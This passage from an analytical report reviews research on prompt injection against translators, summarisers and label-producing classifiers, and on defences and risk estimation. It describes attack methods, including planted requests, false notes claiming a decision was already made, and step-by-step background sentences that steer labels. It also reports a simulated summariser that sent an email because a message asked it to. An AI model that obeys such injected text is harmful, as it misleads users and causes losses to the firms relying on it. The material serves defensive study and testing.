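They did this for seven tasks, including translation and the summarising of news, product reviews and computer code, with at most 400 training examples each. They then attacked the models with ten injections from a public hacking competition and three written for each task, placing each at the start, in the middle or at the end of the text. An attack succeeded if the model returned a particular word and nothing else. The best attacks worked 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only two of 23,400 attempts worked against the Jatmo models. For translation, the best attack succeeded every time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and never against the Jatmo model, whose translations received ratings 1% lower. (GPT-3.5-Turbo did the rating,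 so it was judging its own work against a competitor's.)

On this evidence, task-focused training preserves nearly all of a model's quality while removing nearly all of its tendency to obey instructions in the text it processes. But Piet and colleagues measured quality only on ordinary passages. On hostile ones, they checked only whether the attack had succeeded, so a model that skipped or garbled the injected sentence would count as secure. Their results therefore don't show whether a model can understand an injected instruction without obeying it.

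The main practical drawback is that a firm needs a separate model for every task, so it can't use the method for a chatbot. Data are less of an obstacle, since with one real example and 800 generated by GPT-4, the models stayed within 4% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality. But a firm also needs access to a good base model, and Piet and colleagues complained that suppliers increasingly offered only instruction-tuned ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also a much lower standard than the models used for translation today.

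### A harder test of the same method

Piet and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025) instead used a program that combines and alters injections over many rounds and keeps the ones that work. Suri and McCrae used the Jatmo method to train three base models to summarise beauty-product reviews in groups of three. Half of the 144 attacks on each model were meant to make it add a chosen word to the end of the summary, and the other half were meant to make it give the current date.

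| Model | Overlap with reference summaries (0 to 1) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.43 | 25.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, instruction-tuned | 0.88 | 100% |

Task-focused training still helped a lot, but attacks succeeded far more often, at one in ten or one in four rather than two in 23,400. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which now counted a summary with an extra word at the end as a successful attack. Suri and McCrae also found that the base models still tended to act on words such as "append" and "rewrite". They attribute this to pre-training on tutorials and how-to pages, where someone asks for something and the text then supplies it. If so, instruction tuning strengthens an existing connection between reading and obeying.

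Suri and McCrae conclude that models which summarise better are easier to hijack. That would count against the idea of a translator with vast knowledge and no obedience, but four models are weak evidence. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries were bound to resemble them, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the only instruction-tuned model. The other three models follow the pattern, but they differ in size and family as well as in quality.

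### Measuring how well a model separates instructions from data

The number of successful attacks depends on both how well a model separates instructions from data and how clever the attacker was. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured separation without an attacker. In one of their 9,160 test cases, the model has to classify the sentiment of a remark about a dull product launch. The prompt also contains a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the request instead of treating it as part of the text.

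Each request appears once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the data, where it should not. The separation score is

separation = (requests answered only among the instructions) / (all requests answered among the instructions)

If a model answers 80 of 100 requests when they appear among the instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they appear in the data, its separation score is 20/80, or 25%. Its utility score is the share of all requests it answers when they appear among the instructions, which is 80% here.

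Without special precautions, nine models had separation scores between 13% and 73%. As with Sun and Miceli-Barone's translators, more capable models often did worse. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 57% and GPT-4 scored 21%. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle to do two things at once. They then tried three remedies, and the table shows the averages for the seven models that were not from OpenAI.

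| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best of several explanatory prompts | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Extra prompt text found by automatic search | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning to ignore requests in the data | 95.5% | 50.0% |

A good prompt raised GPT-4's separation to 95% with no loss of utility, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the test cases. Even with that prompt, it answered hundreds of requests that it should not have.

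Fine-tuning was the only remedy that worked well for the other models, and it made them less likely to answer requests wherever they appeared. This is a serious loss for a general assistant but matters much less for a translator, which doesn't need to answer questions. But a model that ignores requests among its instructions may also fail to follow the instruction to translate. Jatmo avoids this problem because its models need no instruction.

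### Building the separation into the model

The developer of a translation service knows that everything the user pastes in is data. Several researchers have tried to convey this to the model in a form that the pasted text cannot imitate.

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Normally "delete" has the same embedding in the developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the embedding of every data token, such as those in the email, by 90 degrees, replacing each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, *a*). The rotation preserves the relations between words, so the model can reuse what it has learned about them, but it also marks every data token in a way that no wording can remove. They then trained the models on ordinary requests and responses, without any attacks.

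Separation was 12 to 44 percentage points higher than in models that had the same training but only written markers around the data. Utility stayed about the same for most models. Attacks still succeeded, but less often. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections hidden in text, and from 45% to 36% on another.

Zverev and Kortukov's team also looked inside one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, and found a pattern of activity that distinguishes instructions from other text. In the ordinary version, 39% of the tokens in requests planted in the data activated this pattern, compared with 15% in the ASIDE version. When the team removed the rotation from only the planted requests, the ASIDE model carried out nearly twice as many of them. This is the most direct evidence that understanding and obedience can be separated inside a language model, because changing how the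 model marks a request altered how often it complied, even though the wording stayed the same.

Three members of that team later worked on a different method, described in *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. Some heads matter more for following instructions and others for tasks such as copying. The method gives every head an adjustable gate for untrusted text, a number *g* between 0 and 1. The head multiplies the weight of each untrusted token by *g*, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If a head splits its weight equally between a trusted token and an untrusted one, a gate of 0.1 changes their shares to 1/1.1 and 0.1/1.1, or about 91% and 9%. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the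 untrusted text.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, this method trains only 46,080 numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. The table compares it with SecAlign, a leading method that fine-tunes a model to follow the user's instructions over injected ones. The attackers were other language models trained by trial and error to write injections, and each figure is the best result that any of them achieved.

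| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The gated models did almost as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. ASIDE did badly in the same comparison. On one set of tasks that required tools, a model with rotated embeddings completed only 10%, so the small loss of performance that its developers had measured did not hold for every kind of task.

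The figures may somewhat overstate how well the gates work. An attacker that learns by trial and error needs some early successes to learn from, and the one trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3% of its training attempts. It ended up weaker against the gates than an attacker trained against SecAlign. An attacker with full access to the model's weights did much better, reaching a 50% success rate against the gates with about three times the computation it needed against the other versions. The gates therefore make hijacking harder but not impossible. These tests involved agents that use tools. Nobody seems to have run them on a plain translator, which should be an easier case because none of its input is supposed to be an instruction.

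### Why a summary is harder to protect

Anyone who reads both languages can fairly easily spot when a translator has obeyed a request instead of translating it, because the correct translation is obvious. A summariser has to choose what to leave out, and a hostile sentence can influence that choice without leaving much trace. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)*, give the example of a restaurant owner who posts a review containing an injection that makes a model promote his restaurant. The result might look like a normal paragraph of praise. Piet and colleagues describe the reverse, in which a single review from a competitor leads to a summary stating that every customer hated the product.

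In Suri and McCrae's experiment, text in a review changed a summary. The word they added appeared at the end of the summary in 14% to 26% of attempts against the task-focused models and in every attempt against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The word was harmless, but an attacker could have tried adding a telephone number. Google warns users of its Workspace office software that a stranger can share a document or message containing an injection, which takes effect when the user brings that content into a Gemini prompt.

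A summariser can obey instructions in a text even when no attacker wrote them. In a simulation by Zverev and colleagues, a model was told to summarise a user's emails and not to act on requests in them. One email, from a coworker planning a team event, asked for a quick reply to confirm receipt, and the model sent one. The coworker had meant the request for the user, who would probably have wanted to know about it.

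A summariser that cannot send emails can affect only the person who reads its summary. That effect is still considerable, because people ask for summaries to avoid reading the original, so they rarely see the sentence that hijacked the summariser. The attacker's words also appear to come from a service they trust. A firm could have a second model compare the summary with the original, but that model would have to read the same text and might be hijacked too.

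### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because language models have no boundary between instructions and data, and the available defences only add one on top. He calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises firms to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He recommends reducing the likelihood and the damage of attacks instead, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

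Research published since then mostly agrees about current systems. *Heads of Security*, from October 2026, describes prompt injection as "largely unsolved". In its tests, one trained attacker succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent commercial model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels and written warnings as useful practice but not as a hard boundary.

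*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation. This is the usual design, but the proof does not cover models whose architecture enforces a separation. ASIDE and the attention gates are attempts to build one, although neither has stopped every attack. Perfect prevention is also a stricter standard than most translators need to meet.

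David C relays a rule for system designers from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than a given party while it is processing that party's text. A plain translator satisfies this rule because it has no tools or secrets to misuse. But the rule can't protect a reader who relies on the translation. Someone about to sign a contract that the other side wrote in a language he doesn't know should still pay a person to check the translation, a precaution Bar-Hillel's 1960 work supports for a different reason.

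## What hostile text can do when the output is only a label

Suppose a shop uses a model to sort complaints. The model labels each customer's message "refund", "replace", "reject" or "ask a clerk", and if the label is "refund", the shop's software pays immediately. A dishonest customer can at most make the model return the wrong label, but if that label is "refund", he gets money he isn't owed. A customer hijacks the system when his message makes the model return the label he chose.

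### Commands and evidence

The customer can write text that tells the system what to answer, such as an instruction to choose "refund". Or he can give it false evidence, such as a claim that the parcel arrived empty.

Separating instructions from data, as ASIDE and the attention gates are meant to do, addresses only the first route. A model with perfect separation would ignore the order but would still have to consider the story about the empty parcel, because the label depends on it. The second route is open wherever the meaning of a text decides the label and an outsider writes part of the text.

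A human clerk who has only the customer's word might pay too. To that extent the second route is ordinary fraud, and a better model would not prevent it. The shop would need another source, such as the weight the courier recorded. But if the model's answer changes because of an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather on the day of delivery, the model has made a mistake, since a clerk would ignore the remark.

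Some text is hard to classify as either an instruction or evidence. A false note that a manager has approved the refund contains no instruction, but it states the answer. It seems best to count it as evidence, because a true note of that kind would be a good reason to pay, and a model that ignored every instruction in a message could still believe it.

Outside the laboratory, people have already used text to try to make a classifier give the wrong label. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes malware containing text meant to make AI security tools classify it as harmless. The attempt failed, but the company believes it was the first documented case.

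One easy defence against commands is to rename the labels, so that an order to answer "negative" no longer matches any of them. Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, analysed results for 200 film reviews, each with an added order to give the wrong answer, under nine model configurations and eight pairs of substitute names. In seven configurations, at least one pair gave better accuracy than "positive" and "negative", by up to 13 percentage points. But the best pair varied, and some made accuracy much worse, as when GPT-5's fell from 49% to 2% with punctuation marks as labels. An attacker who learns the new names can also use them, and renaming does not protect against a reviewer who misdescribes the film.

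### Requests planted in what an agent reads

The most reassuring results are in *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026), which tested Jev on 510 cases from a public collection of attacks on software agents. Each case paired one of 30 attacker goals with one of 17 user tasks. Jev received the user's request, a list of the actions taken so far, and the latest tool result, in which the attacker had planted a request. It then had to choose one of three actions, usually finishing the user's task, using the same tool again, or using the tool the attacker wanted.

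Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 of the 510 cases (1.8%), and in 1.6% of cases when it had eight actions to choose from. Adding the common demand to ignore all previous instructions weakened the attack, and Jev then never chose the attacker's action.

Wu and Lim next gave the attacker access to Jev's probabilities and 24 further tries per case. A program altered the wording and kept a change only if it raised the probability of the attacker's action by at least 0.01. On average, the best probability found rose from 0.043 to 0.084. The final text counted as a success if Jev chose the attacker's action in at least three of five fresh calls, which happened in 18 cases, or 3.5%.

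In 14 of the 18 successes, the attacker wanted emergency services sent out. Only 17 of the 510 cases had that aim, so the attack worked on 14 of those 17 and on 4 of the other 493. One possible reason is that a request for an ambulance is also some evidence that somebody needs one, which would make these cases partly examples of the second route.

Two features of a case were associated with success. The first was the initial margin, meaning the probability of the safe actions minus the probability of the attacker's action before the 24 tries. The second was whether the attacker's text was part of a longer tool result or made up nearly all of it.

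| Initial margin | Hostile text inside a longer result | Hostile text makes up most of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 | 1 of 1 |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

The bottom left cell is encouraging for a system that mostly reads trusted material and makes clear-cut decisions. The refund router is closer to the right-hand column, since the customer writes most of what it reads. The exact proportions deserve little weight, because Wu and Lim looked for these patterns after seeing the results, and all five successes in that column came from a single user task.

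### Context that gives no orders

A sentence can change a system's label even if it contains no instruction. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that had this effect on four systems: Jev, two open decision models, and an ordinary Qwen language model that scored numbered options. The questions came from seven public datasets and covered general knowledge, stories, legal arguments and the choice of software tools.

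For each question that a system initially answered correctly, they took the most probable wrong option as the target. The attack then went as follows:

1. A language model wrote a sentence of background that would make the target seem more plausible while leaving the right answer right.
2. A separate run of the same model, which did not know the target, rejected the sentence if it looked out of place or changed the right answer.
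3. If the sentence passed, the system answered the question with the sentence added.
4. The attack kept building on the additions that had moved the most probability towards the target, up to four sentences per question and 64 tries.

The question and the options stayed the same throughout. The table compares this search with two simpler attacks that added only one sentence.

| System | Correct decisions | One neutral sentence | One sentence written to favour the target | Up to 64 tries |
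|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 508 | 2.2% | 16.9% | 61.4% |
| OpenSourceJev | 328 | 6.4% | 16.2% | 72.6% |
| Von | 328 | 7.6% | 21.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen scorer | 285 | 8.4% | 18.6% | 64.9% |

In one example, Jev assigned a probability of 0.97 to the correct definition of a term in climate ethics. After the attack added a sentence about a related issue between generations, Jev chose the attack's target answer with a probability of 0.54. When Jev was choosing which software tool to use next, the attack succeeded in 86% of the cases Jev had originally gotten right.

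These numbers would mean little if the added sentences had changed the correct answers. Xu and colleagues therefore had three people judge 250 successful additions, mixed with 100 that had passed the automatic check but failed to change the system's answer. The judges did not know the target or the outcome. By majority vote, 229 of the 250 (91.6%) read naturally, left the correct answer unchanged and added no decisive evidence against it. The figure for the unsuccessful additions was 93%.

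In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) ran the JevOut code on 221 of Jev's correct decisions. It succeeded on 125, but a separate model found new facts about the case in 99 of those, and only 24 passed every check. They argue that a decision that changes in response to new facts may well be correct.

The two checks measured different things, so both results can be right. A sentence can add a fact without changing which answer is correct, and the human judges in the first study looked at the correct answer directly. We can reasonably conclude that most of JevOut's successes were real errors, though many depended on invented details that a careful firm could look up. A dishonest customer can invent as many details as he likes, so the refund router must handle them either way.

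Wang and colleagues also wrote an attack that attaches up to ten short comments to a case, each labelled as coming from outside. The comments are allowed to argue about what the case already contains but not to add facts. With up to 100 tries, the attack changed 75 of Jev's 216 correct decisions (34.7%), and the separate check approved the comments in 65 of those 75. On five other models, it changed between 47% and 67% of correct decisions.

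The most effective comments reinterpreted the criterion. In the refund case, a customer might argue that "damaged goods" should cover a dented box. Approved comments overturned 60% of Jev's correct decisions on questions asking for an overall judgement of a long story, compared with 18% on yes-or-no questions about a short passage. A vague question is easier for an attacker to reinterpret, so it is probably worth defining the labels precisely.

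An attacker may not need an argument. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) had three decision models, including Jev, buy groceries in a simulated online shop, choosing between two products in each of six categories. Without any nudge, the models picked a given product 47% to 49% of the time. They picked it 75% to 96% of the time if the page described it as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category, and at least 97.5% of the time if the shop had already selected it. Whoever designs the page can therefore largely decide what the model buys. These choices were not errors like those in JevOut, because neither product was a wrong answer and a satisfaction rating is a fair reason to prefer one.

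### Notes that name the answer

An attacker can also simply claim that the label he wants is correct. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on systems that sort news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. For each of 200 articles, they picked one of the three wrong topics at random and wrote five kinds of text naming it, including a direct command, a false note about the editors' decision and made-up hashtags. They placed each text before the article, after it or in a separate field, which gave fifteen hostile versions of every article.

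They tested five systems: a commercial decision model, an open one, two general language models that answered with an option letter, and a classifier built to judge whether one sentence implies another. Among articles that a system had not already given the attacker's chosen topic, the attack succeeded in 15% to 54% of calls, depending on the system. Low confidence was not a reliable sign that an answer had been hijacked.

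None of this required any searching. On three of the systems, the false editors' note alone succeeded in 16% to 50% of eligible calls. When Yao and colleagues added one handwritten sentence calling the topic certain and asking for full probability, the success rate rose to 95% to 99%. No system's prompt warned it to disregard instructions in the article, so a more careful prompt might have lowered these success rates.

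The false note also worked better than an emphatic command on four of the five systems. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in short fixed texts, where a claim that somebody had already made the decision succeeded up to 57 times as often as an explicit order. Developers have probably trained many models to distrust well-known phrases about ignoring instructions, whereas a report of an earlier decision looks like ordinary evidence. If so, a firm that tests its classifier only with commands will greatly overestimate how well it resists attack.

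Birur and colleagues also measured how well an attacker can choose which wrong answer a model gives. They took 240 texts from 16 tasks, such as routing complaints and rating security flaws, and targeted every wrong option separately, giving 990 targets for each of seven models. The attacker could only add text to one field and had up to 256 tries per target. The attacker got the model to give the chosen wrong answer on 32% to 99% of the targets where it had first answered correctly, and a typical success took 17 to 72 tries.

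An attacker has more difficulty steering a model to every possible wrong answer when there are many of them. On tasks with at least six options, an attacker could do this for only one or two of about 105 correct decisions by two versions of Jev. For a small classifier called GLiNER2.5, the attacker could do it for all 93 correct decisions.

Another comparison in *JevBreak* bears on the view that a bounded output keeps a task narrow. Birur and colleagues attacked one model, GPT-6 Luna, through two interfaces. The attacks succeeded on 88% of targets through the typed interface, 77% through ordinary chat, and 60% when the model could reason before answering in chat. The typed interface still guaranteed an answer from the list, but it did not make that answer harder to steer. Other models might show a smaller gap or none.

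### Why the rates differ so much

Hijack rates range from 2% to 99%, partly because researchers used different methods and partly because they tested different models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test in which decision models judged answers and an attacker added a false evaluator's note. The same note reversed at most 4.7% of verdicts on five of the models, 23.3% on Jev 1.14 and 49.0% on Mercury-Decide.

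Several of the studies used Jev 1.13, and all the figures in this table are for that version. Differences between the figures are therefore not due to the model, though the tasks also differ. The row on a stranger's opinion comes from Wang and colleagues, who repeated an older attack for comparison.

| Hostile text | Tries per case | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A planted request | 1 | 1.8% |
| The same request, reworded with the help of Jev's probabilities | 24 more | 3.5% |
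| One neutral background sentence | 1 | 2.2% |
| One background sentence favouring the target | 1 | 16.9% |
| A stranger's opinion naming a wrong answer | 1 | 17.1% |
| Comments that add no facts | Up to 100 | 34.7% |
| Background sentences, improved step by step | Up to 64 | 61.4% |

The kind of text matters. Twenty-four extra tries barely helped a planted request succeed, while a single well-aimed background sentence was much more effective without extra tries. The planted requests also asked for something unrelated to the user's task, whereas the background sentences supported a somewhat plausible answer already on the list. JevOut always targeted the most probable wrong option, which is easier than targeting whichever option an attacker would profit from.

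More tries help, but less than simple arithmetic would predict. If each background sentence had an independent 16.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.169)<sup>64</sup> ≈ 0.99999

Xu and colleagues changed 48% of Jev's decisions when they made up to 64 independent attempts on each. Many decisions must therefore be much harder to change than others.

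The initial margin partly explains this. Requests planted in longer text changed almost none of the decisions with a large margin, but JevOut changed 45.5% of the decisions in which Jev had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9.

The attacker's share of the input probably matters too, since a request that fails inside a long tool result may succeed when the input contains little else. None of these studies varied the share while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is less well supported than the others.

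The studies counted success differently. Wu and Lim required three wins in five fresh calls. Xu and colleagues counted a decision as a success if any of up to 64 tries reached the target, and Wang and colleagues accepted any wrong answer that won by a clear margin. The 15% to 54% for news articles is an average over fixed texts, so an attacker who used only the best text would do better.

### Deciding without the outsider's text

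A firm could avoid all of these attacks if outsiders' text had no influence on the decision. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to do this called the Provenance Gate. It relies on knowing who wrote each piece of text. In a dispute over an order, for example, the shop's own records and its staff's notes might be authorised, while comments from customers are not.

The system asks the model for two decisions, one based on all the input and one based only on the authorised material. It always acts on the second. If the two differ, it reports an attempt to change the result through outside text. The second decision never uses outsiders' comments, so no wording in them can affect it, however many times an attacker tries. The proof assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input and that the source labels are right.

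In tests, the gate stopped all 75 of the successful attacks on Jev. Four defences that warned the model about the comments, or marked them off from the rest of the input, stopped between 41% and 57% of these attacks. When the attacker adapted to these defences, each reduced the number of successful attacks by only 24% to 38%.

The guarantee is strong because the gate simply stops comments from changing the decision. The shop would get the same decisions if it never showed the comments to the model, so the gate mainly adds the warning. The gate also blocks true comments, so if a customer correctly points out that the tracking number belongs to somebody else's parcel, the decision will not change until an authorised person enters the correction.

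The gate also needs correct source labels. JevOut inserts its sentences into the record itself, where the gate would trust them, just as it would trust entries from a dishonest employee. The gate also uses the model to check whether an authorised entry changes the rule instead of the facts, and passes such cases to a person. On the smallest model tested, this check wrongly stopped 45.5% of legitimate changes.

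The gate is unavailable for many tasks with open input, because the outsider's text is what the system has to classify. This is true of a complaint sent to the refund router, an email reaching a spam filter, or a CV sent to an employer. The shop can still limit the customer's influence on the refund decision as much as possible, for instance by having ordinary code check the order number, the payment and the delivery record.

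### What 1,800 wrong refunds cost

Suppose 100,000 hostile messages reach the refund router in a year and 1.8% of them succeed, the same rate as in the first test on Jev. The router will issue 1,800 wrong refunds. At a hypothetical average of €40 each, the shop loses €72,000, even though every output was a valid label. The table shows how the damage changes if the same label triggers something other than a refund.

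| What the label "refund" triggers | Result of 1,800 hijacks |
|---|---|
| The software pays €40 at once | €72,000 lost |
| The software pays only for a real order, and only once | Dishonest buyers get back at most what they paid |
| A clerk spends five minutes on each case before paying | 150 hours of work and perhaps a few wrong refunds |
| A monthly report counts the complaint | A slightly wrong statistic |

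The calculation treats 1.8% as a fixed rate, but in the test on Jev it was the share of cases in which the attack worked. After the 24 extra tries, 488 of the 510 cases never produced the attacker's action in five calls, while 18 produced it in most of the five. A customer whose message fails may gain nothing by sending it again, but one who finds a message that works can post it on a forum. If all 100,000 people then use it successfully, the shop loses €4 million. A limit of 50 automatic refunds a day would cap the loss at €2,000 a day whatever the hijack rate, but some honest customers would have to wait.

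The most dangerous label may be the one that leads to no further action. In the tasks that Birur and colleagues chose, an attacker might want software to dismiss a live password as a test value, treat a critical security flaw as routine, or mark a restrictive contract clause as not needing a lawyer's review. In one example, 15 to 18 tries on each of the seven models were enough to get a real credential labeled a "placeholder". A hijack rate of 1.8% would be tolerable in a monthly report, but an attacker may need only one such mistake.

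### Measuring the risk for a deployed system

A firm can write its expected loss as

*L* = *N* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *h<sub>j</sub>c<sub>j</sub>*

Here *N* is the number of hostile messages, *h<sub>j</sub>* is the share of them that wrongly produce label *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the cost of acting on that label. The firm can usually work out the costs from its own software. It has to measure the hijack rates, *h<sub>j</sub>*, on its own task, with its own labels and the exact version of the model it uses. Published rates are a poor substitute. Accuracy on ordinary messages is too, because Birur and colleagues found models with almost the same accuracy whose hijack rates differed by about 20 percentage points.

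The test should let the attacker write only in the fields an outsider can reach, and aim for the labels an attacker would profit from. The attacks should include commands, false notes, invented facts and arguments about the criterion, because a system may resist one and fail on another. The firm should also record the margins on genuine messages before any attack, to find out how many of its decisions a small push could change.

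The number of tries to allow depends on what the attacker can observe. A customer learns whether he got a refund but not the probability behind it, and a shop can limit how often he applies. Hiding the probabilities is a worthwhile but partial defence. On 140 of Jev's decisions, a search guided by probabilities succeeded only 7.1 percentage points more often than one guided by the label alone. An attacker can also practise on another model. 21% to 31% of JevOut's attacks carried over unchanged between models with different weights.

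Each apparent success needs two checks. The first is to run the altered message again in fresh calls to see whether it works reliably. The second is to have people who don't know the outcome read the original and altered messages and choose the right label for each. If the altered message also deceives them, the shop needs a way to verify the customer's story more than it needs a different model.

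The size of the test limits what a good result can prove. If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the firm can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. With 300 attacks that limit is 1%, which still allows 1,000 wrong refunds in 100,000 hostile messages. With 3,000 attacks it is 0.1%, or 100 refunds. Near-copies of the same attack add little. Wu and Lim had 510 cases but only 30 aims and 17 tasks, and the 95% interval for their 3.5% success rate ran from 0 to 10%. The firm would learn more from thirty new kinds of lie than from another thousand versions of the empty parcel. It should also give its clerks the same messages to find out how many of the 1,800 refunds they would have paid anyway.

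## Whether a system can recognise inputs that lie outside its task

If open input is the problem, a firm could put a gate in front of its system that admits only inputs belonging to the task. The shop's refund router would then never receive a poem or a job application. But the gate must accept any input and return a single bit, "admit" or "refuse", so it performs an output-narrow task itself. It may lack the knowledge to classify an unusual message, and a hostile message can target the gate as well as the router behind it.

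Even a perfect gate would solve only part of the problem, because false messages can lie within the task. A customer's false claim that his parcel arrived empty is still a complaint, which the router is meant to handle, so the gate should let it through.

Refusals also create work, because a refused input usually goes to a person. A gate that refused everything would never admit a bad input, so a gate's error rate means little without the share of harmless inputs it refuses.

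### Gates that check a grammar

A chess program can reject every illegal position, because a few lines of code can check any position against the rules. METEO similarly left sentences it could not analyse to human translators.

A check based on an explicit rule works because the rule defines which inputs belong, so it handles unfamiliar inputs as reliably as familiar ones. A trained gate infers the boundary from examples and may get it wrong where examples were scarce. Publishing the rule-based check's code does not help an opponent much, since it reveals only which inputs are legal. This is why language-theoretic security recommends checking the whole input against a simple grammar.

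The guarantee covers only the form of the input. KataGo lost to legal moves, and METEO mistranslated "little chance" because the phrase fit its grammar. The refund router has a more basic problem. Complaints, like CVs, have no known grammar of this kind, so the shop would have to train its gate on examples.

### Referring doubtful inputs to a person

The simplest learned gate uses the confidence of the system it protects. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, trace the literature on this idea to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Chow's rule compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of passing the input on. Suppose an error costs 1, a referral costs 0.05 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the system is right with probability *p*, answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so it should refer the input whenever

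1 − *p* > 0.05, or *p* < 0.95

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop €40 and referring a message to a clerk costs €2. The router labels 800 messages with a confidence of 0.99, 150 with 0.90 and 50 with 0.60. If it acts on all of them, it will make about 8 + 15 + 20 = 43 errors, which cost €1,720. Referring all 1,000 costs €2,000. Under Chow's rule, the router refers the 200 doubtful messages for €400 and makes about 8 errors on the rest for €320, a total of €720.

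No other threshold does better, as long as the confidence figures are accurate, meaning that the router is correct on 90% of the messages it gives a confidence of 0.90. The shop can check this on its usual mail, but the result may not hold for a new kind of message. Suppose the router gives complaints about a newly launched product a confidence of 0.97 but is correct on only 60% of them. Under Chow's rule, it would answer every one, at an average cost of 0.40, eight times the cost of a referral.

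High confidence on strange inputs arises partly because the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities uses only the differences between the scores. Scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give the top option 81%, and so do scores of −7, −9, −10 and −10, even if the low scores mean that the network found little support for any option. Another common measure, the energy score, is the logarithm of Σ exp(*z*), where *z* is the score of each option. It distinguishes the two sets, giving 3.2 for the first and −6.8 for the second. But this helps only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs low scores, which ordinary training does not ensure. An opponent can also raise the scores. In the tests on news articles, low confidence was not a reliable sign of a hijack.

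### When a gate can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs

A better method might still learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs after seeing only familiar ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which this is possible. The learner trains on labelled examples from a familiar source, but in use an unknown share of its inputs comes from another source it has never seen. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best classifier available to it. The algorithm must do this for every pair of sources in a given collection, so learnability depends on which pairs the collection contains.

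If the collection contains every possible pair of sources, detection is not learnable for any useful set of classifiers. One reason is that the two sources in a pair may produce some of the same inputs, and a classifier cannot tell from such an input which source produced it.

Detection can remain impossible even if the sources never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this, under mild further conditions, for classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that enough examples will produce a good classifier. Fang and colleagues also showed that standard neural networks can learn detection with non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network suffices.

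Text of limited length meets that condition because the number of possible strings is finite, at about 10<sup>401</sup> for strings of 280 letters and spaces. But the guarantee has little practical use, because it has to hold for every way of dividing the strings between the two sources. A string the gate has not seen could belong to either source, so the gate can safely admit only strings from its training examples. In the worst case, it would need roughly as many examples as there are strings.

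More useful results need some regularity in the inputs. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They showed that detection may be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from non-overlapping sources and the learner can take as many examples as each particular source requires. They also showed that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a fixed distance from every familiar one. A gate that admits only inputs within that distance of a training example never admits an unfamiliar input, and it refuses fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Nobody can say in advance how many examples this will take, unless the familiar inputs all fit in a region of known size.

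Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that conditions like these may explain why detectors do reasonably well on standard tests. In a typical easy test, researchers train a system on small photographs and then show it handwritten digits. Fang and colleagues left open the question of when detection is feasible for inputs that resemble the familiar ones, and an opponent has good reason to send such inputs. For example, a CV with one added sentence is, by most measures, very similar to the same CV without it.

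A weaker requirement is that the gate only rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, without choosing a threshold. But Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for ranking in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, and advised against expecting any detector to work everywhere.

### Guarantees that use the incoming inputs

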